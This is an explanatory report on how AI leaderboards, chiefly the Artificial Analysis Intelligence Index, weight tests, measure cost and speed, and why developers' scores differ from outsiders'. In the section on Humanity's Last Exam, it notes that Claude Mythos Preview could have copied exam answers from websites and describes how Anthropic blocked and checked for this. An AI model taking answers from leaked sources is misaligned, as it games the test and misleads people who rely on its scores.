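Artificial Analysis uses its own open-source harness, Stirrup, for AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt, and a simple harness called mini-swe-agent for both Terminal-Bench tests. All models use the same harness on a given test, so a developer can't gain an advantage by using better software of its own.

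Reasoning effort is the setting that differs most between entries. Under version 5.0, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max. According to Artificial Analysis, the range of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores across effort levels grew from 10 points under version 4.3 to 20 under version 5.0. An index score quoted without its effort level can therefore be off by more than the gap between two companies' best models.

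### How different weights could change the leader

When version 5.0 came out on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Opus was ahead on FrontierCode, by 46% to 42%, and Astra on CritPt, by 72% to 61%. Suppose Artificial Analysis had moved 10 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt:

- Opus 5.5: 58 + 0.10 × (61 − 46) = 59.5
- GPT-6 Astra: 57 + 0.10 × (72 − 42) = 60.0

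With the altered weights, Astra would have led. The calculation is approximate because the totals are rounded and because Astra's 72% is from high effort, while its other figures are from max effort. Given these totals, Astra leads if it scores above 67% on CritPt at max effort. A physics department might well prefer the altered weights, while a software company might well prefer the original ones.

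The official weights also understate the influence of some tests, because a test affects the ranking more when scores on it vary widely. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Opus 5.5 by 18 percentage points on FrontierCode and by 46 on Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode therefore accounts for 2.7 points of the 26-point gap between the two models' total scores, and Terminal-Bench-Science for 6.9.

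Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful than any other available summary. When version 5.0 launched, six different models each led at least one of the nine evaluations, so any choice of weights favours some of them. The index's best defence is that Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and the separate results, so readers can apply their own weights. The choice of tests is also a matter of judgement, and Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is easier to raise a score than to know which scores are worth raising.

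### What each version changed

| Version | Date in 2026 | Added or upgraded | Removed | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA (office tasks), AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (school mathematics), LiveCodeBench | — |
| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, 𝜏³-Banking (customer service) | IFBench (following instructions) | About 20% |
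| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 𝜏³-Banking | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents) | 60% |
| 5.0.1 | November | Improved grading for CritPt v2 | — | 60% |

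VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited the three tests removed in January in their marketing. Artificial Analysis later removed several other tests, including IFBench and GPQA Diamond, because they were saturated. From CritPt, it dropped only the 30 saturated problems, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40.

The weights changed as much as the tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GDPval-AA 20% of the index, more than any other evaluation, but it had removed the test by the end of October. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in its version 4.2 announcement that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait.

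Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first under version 4.2 of the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Version 4.3 added two tests on which Astra did better, and the two models tied for first at 53.

### Why a score needs its version number

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 (v4.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 59 (v4.1) | 47 (v4.3) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 (v4.3) |
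| Claude Fable 5.1, max effort | 66 (v4.1.1) | 53 (v4.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 53 (v4.3) | 57 (v5.0) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (v4.3.2) | 58 (v5.0) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 (v4.3.2) | 25 (v5.0) |

24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reported Fable 5.1's score of 66 on 1 September, the day the model launched. Within the month, the same model scored 53 at the same effort level.

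Harder tests explain much of the fall. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 49% on version 4.0. The test makes up 10% of the index, so this 40-point difference alone lowers the model's index score by four points.

No fixed rule converts scores between versions. The change to version 5.0 left Opus 5.5's score unchanged but lowered Mistral Large 4's score by a third. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) counted twelve models with published or promised weights that lost between 12 and 16 points.

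Scores from older versions of the index remain in news reports. On 7 October, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reported that the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2. Two days later, Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported the same score. A reader who compared that 38 with the version 5.0 ranking would wrongly place the model above Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36, although Mistral's model is at least ten points lower when both are scored on the same version.

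The version number alone does not always identify a model's score. Le Fil IA reported a score of 25 for Mistral Large 4 under version 5.0 on 28 October, and Raschka recorded 26 five days later.

The new version also made closed models look further ahead of open ones, by an amount that depends on the definition of "open". Artificial Analysis announced that the gap had grown from 3 points to 12, but it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its weights were not yet available. Le Fil IA counted only models that people could already download and put the change at 12 to 26 points.

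With version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale for comparisons over a longer period.

### Judges from the companies under test

AI models may favour their own answers, as Arena found when it compared AI judges with people. This matters for the index because its judges come from companies whose models it ranks. AA-Briefcase uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One judge decides each rubric check or comparison, and Artificial Analysis balances how often each judge is used. The same judge always handles a given rubric check, so differences in strictness affect all models equally.

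If every judge on a mixed panel favours its own company's work, companies with no judge on the panel are at a disadvantage. A Claude model would benefit in about a third of its comparisons, while a Mistral or DeepSeek model never would.

Only AA-Briefcase uses a panel of judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and GPT-6 Luna judges the FrontierCode rubrics. These four tests make up 45% of the index. Favouritism is less of a concern for AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, because the judge only checks whether a reply matches a known answer.

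In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three graders, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgement. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and the largest gain, 2.7 points, went to Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These results are mildly reassuring because they do not suggest favouritism towards OpenAI. But the update also changed the 𝜏³-Banking test, so the effect of changing the graders alone is unclear, and a change of nearly a point can decide first place.

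### How much of a lead could be luck

Artificial Analysis gives the main score on a model's page, such as 65 for Fable 5.2, as a whole number without a margin of error. Readers can roughly estimate the margin from the number of tasks and attempts.

For a model that scores about 60% on every test, chance could move the total by up to about 1.6 points in either direction, at the 95% level, if Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks again. If it used new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, the margin could be up to about 3 points. Both figures leave out AA-Briefcase, whose ratings work differently. They are upper limits because they treat every attempt as equally uncertain, whereas most models always solve some tasks and never solve others.

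Most of this uncertainty comes from the small, heavily weighted tests. The two Terminal-Bench tests and CritPt make up 35% of the index but have only 176 tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each of those tasks three or five times, which reduces the effect of chance in a single run but not in which tasks are in the test. A one-point lead, such as Opus 5.5 had over GPT-6 Astra, is too small to establish which model is better, but a ten-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

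### English and text

The index consists mainly of English text. Mistral advertises support for more than 160 languages, but this does not raise its model's score on the index. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate multilingual index that covers 16 languages, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. These questions can reveal a serious weakness in Swahili, for example, but they cannot show whether a model can write a good letter in it.

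A small part of the index uses images. Models that accept images receive them as pages in GDP.pdf and as pictures with 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions. A text-only model gets those 272 questions without the pictures, and Artificial Analysis still counts them, which can lower the model's index score by up to 2.7 points. This penalty is fair to a buyer who needs a model that can read charts, but misleading for one who works only with text.

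### Customers on the leaderboard

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to companies that it ranks. In the public version of its third-quarter 2025 report, Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, named leading AI labs among the subscribers, and offered market intelligence, strategy advice and benchmarking support.

Artificial Analysis also works with developers before their launches. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.5 at all five effort levels, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). It supported Anthropic with an evaluation of Fable 5.1 before release, and in November 2026 it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark for work with complex visual files. That benchmark is not part of the index.

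Early access lets readers see an outside score on launch day. But Artificial Analysis depends on developers for that access and for some of its income, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. As with Arena, there is no evidence that money has changed a score.

Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, settings and weights, and anyone can download Stirrup. Outsiders can therefore repeat the public 40% of the index, at some expense, but not the private 60%. Artificial Analysis roughly tripled the private share between June and October, so readers now have to take more of the index on trust. They also have to trust other organisations, since Cognition supplies FrontierCode and Zapier supplies AutomationBench. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30% of the weight, are Artificial Analysis's own. It has released sample tasks for both, so readers can judge the style of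 the questions, but only the firm can check the full results.

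## How price and speed are measured

Developers often claim that a new model is cheaper or faster as well as better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Of the three leaderboards, Artificial Analysis publishes the most detailed figures for checking such claims.

### The units

Developers usually charge software companies by the token. A million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages of text.

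| Measure | Unit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Input price | Dollars per million tokens | Charge for what the user or harness sends to the model |
| Cached input price | Dollars per million tokens | Lower charge for input that the provider has recently processed and stored |
| Output price | Dollars per million tokens | Charge for what the model generates, including its reasoning |
| Time to first token | Seconds | Wait from sending a request to the first token of any kind |
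| Time to first answer token | Seconds | Wait until the answer itself begins, including any reasoning before it |
| Output speed | Tokens per second | Output tokens divided by the duration of the whole request |
| End-to-end time | Seconds | Time from sending a request to the last token |

Suppose a model starts reasoning after 4 seconds, starts its answer after 12 and finishes after 20, having produced 1,000 tokens. Its time to first token is 4 seconds, its time to first answer token is 12 seconds, its end-to-end time is 20 seconds and its output speed is 50 tokens per second.

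Cached input matters most for agents, because the harness usually resends the whole conversation after every tool call. In an example from Epoch AI, a request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output costs about 8 cents. The same request would cost 53 cents if all the input were charged at the ordinary price of $5 per million tokens.

To compare prices at a glance, Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for each output token. GPT-6 Astra charged $1 for cached input, $10 for other input and $50 for output:

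(7 × $1 + 2 × $10 + 1 × $50) / 10 = $7.70 per million tokens

Real work can have a very different mix of input and output tokens. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 took in 28.3 billion tokens and produced 275 million, a ratio of 103 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

Each developer also has its own way of dividing text into tokens. If one model divides a page into 20% more tokens than another, reading that page costs 20% more at the same list price.

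### How Artificial Analysis times a model

A model's speed depends on the endpoint, the online service through which customers reach it. Artificial Analysis normally uses the developer's own endpoint for both price and speed. If a model has no such representative endpoint, Artificial Analysis uses the median price and speed across the endpoints it has measured.

Artificial Analysis runs its speed tests every six hours, or every 18 hours for models that have been replaced. It sends single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, and runs an agent task with several turns. Every endpoint in a run gets the same prompts and handles several requests at once, as it would in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis takes the median result for each type of request in each run, averages these medians over the past five days (about 20 runs), and averages the results across types with equal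 weight.

Some developers hide their models' reasoning. Artificial Analysis still counts those tokens, using the number the provider reports, so hidden reasoning adds to both the token count and the cost. The time to first answer token also includes hidden reasoning, so it compares models more fairly than the time to first token, which stops at the first reasoning token if the provider shows the reasoning.

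This method dates from 3 November 2026. Before then, the main speed figure was the median for 10,000-token prompts over 72 hours, and it left out the wait for the first token. In the example above, the old definition would have given 62.5 tokens per second instead of 50, so speeds from October and December are not comparable.

All the tests run from one Google data centre region in the central United States, which favours providers with servers nearby. Providers also have an incentive to give test traffic special treatment. Artificial Analysis forbids this and compares results from its main account with results from accounts that look like an ordinary developer's.

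NVIDIA explains that the time to first token includes waiting in a queue, processing the prompt and sending data over the network. It therefore grows with the length of the prompt, and it grows faster for some models than for others. Epoch AI timed several models with reasoning switched off. On its fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both take a little under 2 seconds at 100,000 tokens, but at 850,000 tokens Sol takes about 18 seconds and Sonnet about 11.5. Artificial Analysis's single requests stop at 100,000 tokens, so its results would not show this difference.

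### Why the list price misleads

Suppose model A charges $10 per million output tokens and model B charges $5. A needs 20,000 output tokens for a certain task, while B reasons at greater length and needs 60,000. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, the task costs 20 cents with A and 30 cents with B. Model B costs half as much per output token but 1.5 times as much for this task.

In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 had a list price of $3 for input and $15 for output, 40% below Claude Opus 4.8. It still cost about 15% more per task on the Intelligence Index because it used more tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

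Such reversals are common. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study that compared models on the same tasks and found the model with the lower list price actually cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. Most of the variation comes from reasoning. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning took up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. *OckBench* (2025) found that models often spend many tokens on problems they then fail to solve, which can make a model with a low token price expensive to use.

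A price cut may not lower the total cost either. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of cached input from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that this saved about $1.40 per task, which implies nearly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task. But Fable 5.1 produced 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and the cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.76.

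### Cost per task

To calculate the cost per task, Artificial Analysis divides the cost of all the tokens used in each test in the index by the number of tasks in that test. It then averages these costs across the tests, with the same weights it uses to average the scores.

Cost per success is the cost per task divided by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failed tasks. If model A costs $1.00 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $1.25. If model B costs $0.60 per task and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs $1.50. B costs less per task, but A is cheaper for a buyer who can use only successful work and can tell when a task has failed.

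The table compares two leading models at max effort, using figures from November 2026 under version 5 of the index. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| List price, input / output | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 275 million | 54.3 million |
| Cost of those output tokens | $11,000 | $2,715 |
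| Average cost per task | $26.54 | $6.24 |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 103 | 45 |
| Average time per task | 44.1 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| Index score | 65 | 57 |

Fable's list price is 20% lower, but its cost per task is more than four times as high. It generates tokens more than twice as fast but takes more than twice as long per task, because it produces about five times as many. Artificial Analysis estimates these times by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed, which leaves out the time that tools take to run. Franzen reports that Fable's "fast mode" generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, but it may still not finish sooner than a less verbose model.

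The full cost of running the index also includes input. In June 2026, The Decoder reported a cost of $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's list price was also exactly double Opus 4.8's, so in that case the list price was a good guide to relative cost.

Input can account for much of the difference in cost between two models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* lists that open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z AI, at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Yet the model cost $5.01 per task, 80% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and scored only 32. Its output tokens for the whole index would cost about $600, so most of its total probably came from input.

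Artificial Analysis also measured GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels on OpenAI's own endpoint.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, millions | Time to first answer token | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3 s | 3.1 min |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6 s | 6.6 min |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 37 s | 8.0 min |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 97 s | 9.4 min |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 200 s | 19.2 min |

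Going from high to max effort adds two points to the score and more than doubles the time per task. If a developer quotes the score at max effort and the speed at low effort, no customer can get both from the same setting.

### Why the same model's figures change

The cost per task depends heavily on the tasks. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra at max effort. By November the figure was $6.24 at the same list price, because version 5 of the index had different tests. Claude Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At its current weight of 15%, that test would add $2.67 to the model's average cost per task, which is more than the whole average in July, before the index included AA-Briefcase. A company that mainly sorts short emails will pay far less per task than these averages,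 and should measure the cost on its own work.

Prices change too. Anthropic sold Sonnet 5 at a third off until 1 September 2026, which made it cheaper per task than Opus 4.8 for two months. Some prices depend on the length of the request. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charged twice the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price for requests to its GPT-5.6 models with more than 272,000 input tokens. Large customers may negotiate private discounts, which do not appear in figures based on public prices.

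Speed varies with the load on the provider's servers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a time to first answer token of 214 seconds, 14 seconds more than in the table above for the same model, effort and endpoint. A claim that a model is 5% faster is therefore hard to confirm from a single reading.

### One model, many hosts

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. At least 22 companies offer Z AI's GLM-5.3-Flash. Each sets its own price, and its speed depends on its hardware and how many customers share it. Accuracy can also differ between companies. Some use quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory and increase speed. Limits on answer length and errors in handling tool calls can also affect accuracy.

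In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure these differences. As a reference, it runs the official weights on hardware it rents or owns. It then gives each host the same three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard exam questions and 25 questions about long documents. It repeats each test three or ten times and reports a host's result as a percentage of the reference, with a 95% confidence interval (Artificial Analysis, *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*).

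Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, while the reference scored 37%. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored no more than half as high as the reference on the exam questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

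The worst hosts of the first two models produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. This makes a host look cheaper and faster per task, even though it is returning less of the model's normal output. Artificial Analysis therefore excludes hosts with accuracy below 90% from its chart of cost and time for GLM-5.3-Flash. A host with only the tool-calling problem would score about 86% overall and would be excluded.

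Customers can't easily predict these problems. After an earlier comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts, Willison observed that even knowing a host's quantization may not be enough to predict the model's performance. A developer's score for an open-weight model is a reliable guide only if the customer's host runs the model properly.

### The frontier of capability and cost

Artificial Analysis plots each model's index score against its cost per task. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These figures are for 17 July 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

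| Model | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 60 | $2.75 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 59 | $1.04 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5, high | 54 | $0.31 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 51 | $0.21 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.1, xhigh | 51 | $0.26 | No, Luna has the same score and costs less |
| GLM-5.2, max | 51 | $0.32 | No, Grok 4.5 scores higher and costs less |

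GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level a week earlier. Two weeks later, DeepSeek released a model that scored 50 at about $0.028 per task, according to Willison (2026). Luna cost more than seven times as much, but its one-point lead would keep it on the frontier, and a lead that small could easily be luck. Being on the frontier is therefore a weak recommendation when it depends on only a point or two.

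A developer that claims "the same quality at a lower cost" has to show that its model costs less per task, not just per token, and scores about as well as the older model on the same version of the index. It also has to state the effort level used for each model. Claude Opus 5 met this standard in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave it 61 points to Fable 5's 60, both at max effort, and found that it cost 26% less per task. But both are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at about half of Opus 5's cost.

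On 17 November, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. That saving is far too large to be explained by how cost is measured. But whether the quality is the same depends on the work. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the index of coding agents, mainly because it left out more key facts when answering questions about code.

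## Why a developer's number and an outsider's number differ

A developer and an independent tester can run the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. The gap may be due to chance or to a mistake by one of them. Often they used the same benchmark name for tests with different questions, tools or limits.

| Model and test | Developer's figure | Outsider's figure | Likely cause of the gap |
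|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7%, 2025 | 84.5%, Epoch AI | Chance |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA Diamond | 71.5%, 2025 | 71.7%, Epoch AI | Chance |
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25%, December 2024 | About 10%, Epoch AI, April 2025 | More computing, and a version that OpenAI did not release |
| Claude Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam | 57.8% without tools, September 2026 | 53%, Artificial Analysis, after the June 2026 launch | Refused questions, and something else in the set-up |
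| Claude Opus 5.5, FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5%, November 2026 | 46%, Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Rounding |

### Where the figures agree

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, on one model from each of eight developers and compared its scores with the published ones. The published score was 0.4 to 2.8 points higher for six of the models. Epoch AI's score was 0.2 points higher for DeepSeek R1 and 2.7 points higher for Mistral Large. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

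None of the gaps was statistically significant, but the comparison could only have detected gaps of more than 4.3 points for GPT-5 and more than 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1. The seven scores published by developers were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, a difference small enough to be chance. One of the seven was Meta's 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, which was close to Epoch AI's 67%, even though Meta's Arena score for Maverick had come from a different version of the model.

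The FrontierCode figures in the table agree, even though the test is much more complicated and needs a harness and an AI judge. GPT-6 Astra's two scores were also close, at 42.8% in Anthropic's launch table and 42% from Artificial Analysis. However, Anthropic does not say who ran that row of its table, so the match is weak evidence about Anthropic's own testing.

### o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement is over o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, while other models solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested the public model within days of its release in April 2025 and got about 10%.

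BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. The higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the public model. Epoch AI said the difference might be due to OpenAI using a more powerful internal harness, more computing power on each problem, or a different set of problems.

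OpenAI used 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. OpenAI's score of 25% means that o3 solved 45 problems. If the newer set had kept all 45 and o3 had solved them again, it would have scored 15.5% even if it had failed every added problem. The change of problems therefore cannot by itself explain Epoch AI's score of 10%, unless Epoch AI had dropped many of the ones that o3 solved. Chance cannot explain it either, since the margin of error on 10% of 290 problems is about 3.5 points. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the computing, the harness and the model itself.

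OpenAI may well have reported its result accurately. But people who took "over 25%" as a forecast of what they would get from o3 were badly misled, and they could not check the figure until the model came out.

### Different questions

FrontierMath has changed again since then, and Epoch AI now lists an old and a new version separately. Even when a benchmark stays the same, a tester may leave out questions it cannot get to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, because of problems with its infrastructure.

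A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks has solved about 334. On the full set of 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. Leaving out those tasks could therefore have raised its score by up to 3.2 points or lowered it by up to 1.4.

### Tools on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions. Developers often publish two scores on it, one for the model alone and one for the model with tools. R&D World (2026) and the software company Vellum reproduce the developers' figures from 2026.

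| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

A score "with tools" can reflect a great deal of help. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens. It could also have found the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model then read all the transcripts, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if it confirmed that Mythos Preview had taken it from such a site.

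A developer's score and an outsider's score may come from different versions of the same exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the full Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with tools. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this set as half reasoning and half knowledge, and the model gets one attempt at each question and no tools. Because the questions and conditions differ, the 6-point gap is not a reliable measure of Fable's lead over Opus.

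Tools could account for Fable 5.2's entire apparent lead over Opus 5.5. If they added between 4 and 11 points, as they did for the models in the table, Fable 5.2 would score between 63% and 70% without them, a range that includes Opus 5.5's 68%. Even this adjusted comparison is unreliable because the two scores come from different sets of questions, and these figures don't show whether HLE-Diamond is easier or harder than the full exam.

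### The harness

Coding tests always involve some tools, so for them the question is how much the rest of the harness matters. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in each of three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Pi, a simple open-source program. Five of the six researchers were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the sixth was at Arena, which also provided access to the models.

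The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Lite, which consists of fairly self-contained bug fixes, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every combination attempted every task three times, at the harness's high-effort setting with a limit of 100 turns. To compare costs, the researchers applied a single price list, from 1 September 2026, to all the tokens. They cut off internet access on SWE-bench Lite so that agents could not look up the fix.

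*Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that success rates hardly changed with the harness, but the cost of the same quality varied by up to a factor of five. Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of its tasks in all three harnesses, yet it cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi. One reason is that Claude Code's first request to the model contained ten times as much text as Pi's.

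The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on success. A model that passes 97% of its tasks has only 3 points left to gain from a better harness. With 30 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 60% can reach 18 points. Comparing harnesses on the same tasks narrows that margin, but the study could still have missed a difference of a few points.

A study from Shandong University used many more tasks. It ran five open models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent on 45 especially hard tasks and 447 others (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten*). *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that on the larger set, the success rates of the most elaborate harness and the simplest were equivalent to within 5 points, while the third harness did worse. On the hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the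 median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged set-up.

Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran the model Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, 30 times each, and the pass rates ranged from 50% to 66.7%. If repeating a run changes 13% of outcomes here too, each configuration's score has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points from chance alone. Twelve identical configurations would then differ by about 15 points from best to worst, so chance could explain nearly all of the 16.7-point range. It could hardly explain the range in cost, which ran from $1.05 to $18.34 per task.

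Developers' own harnesses don't have a clear advantage either. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran the same 80 private tasks in the developer's software and in a neutral harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The margins of error were wide, at up to 10 points for Opus. Opus's overall scores were close, but Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repairs to existing projects and 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, and Arjmandi divided the tasks after seeing the results, so this difference between task types needs a new test.

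Other work has found larger effects. Epoch AI reports that the choice of harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models depend more on the harness. *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness improved Terminal-Bench 2.0 results about as much as choosing the best model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found that even a single harness can give different results when it is configured to shorten old tool results and step in when an agent is stuck.

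These findings are compatible. A bad harness can ruin a good model's score, and the harnesses on public leaderboards vary widely in quality. The studies that found little difference mostly compared competent harnesses running recent models. A gap of 2 or 3 points between a developer and an outsider could easily come from the harness or from chance, but a gap of 15 points between two good harnesses would be surprising and would need a specific explanation.

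The outsider's harness can also cause the difference. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many models' scores jumped after Epoch AI improved its set-up. The models had not changed, so the earlier independent figures had been too low.

### Effort, tokens and time

Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice between two good harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 43 at low effort to 57 at max. An outsider may also request one effort level and get another. When Epoch AI tested the open model gpt-oss-120b through the service OpenRouter, the effort setting was not passed correctly to one host, Amazon Bedrock, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

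Limits on length and time can cut off a model that was about to succeed. The same model needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and several hosts did not allow that many. In Arjmandi's study, 81 runs reached the time limit, and in 22 of them the agent had already written a fix that passed the tests. A tester who counts every unfinished run as a failure will therefore report a lower score than one who grades whatever the agent has produced.

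Prompt wording now seems to matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Repeating the test with identical settings produced a similar spread.

### One attempt, several attempts or every attempt

Developers can raise a score by giving the model several attempts and combining the answers. A model that gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time will be right 68% of the time if the tester takes the majority of five answers. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, majority voting lowers the figure to 32%. Voting therefore helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had used this method to inflate their GPQA scores.

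On coding tasks, a harness can generate several fixes and select one. According to Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and about 70% with a custom harness of this kind. An outsider who gave the model one attempt at each task could not have reproduced the higher figure.

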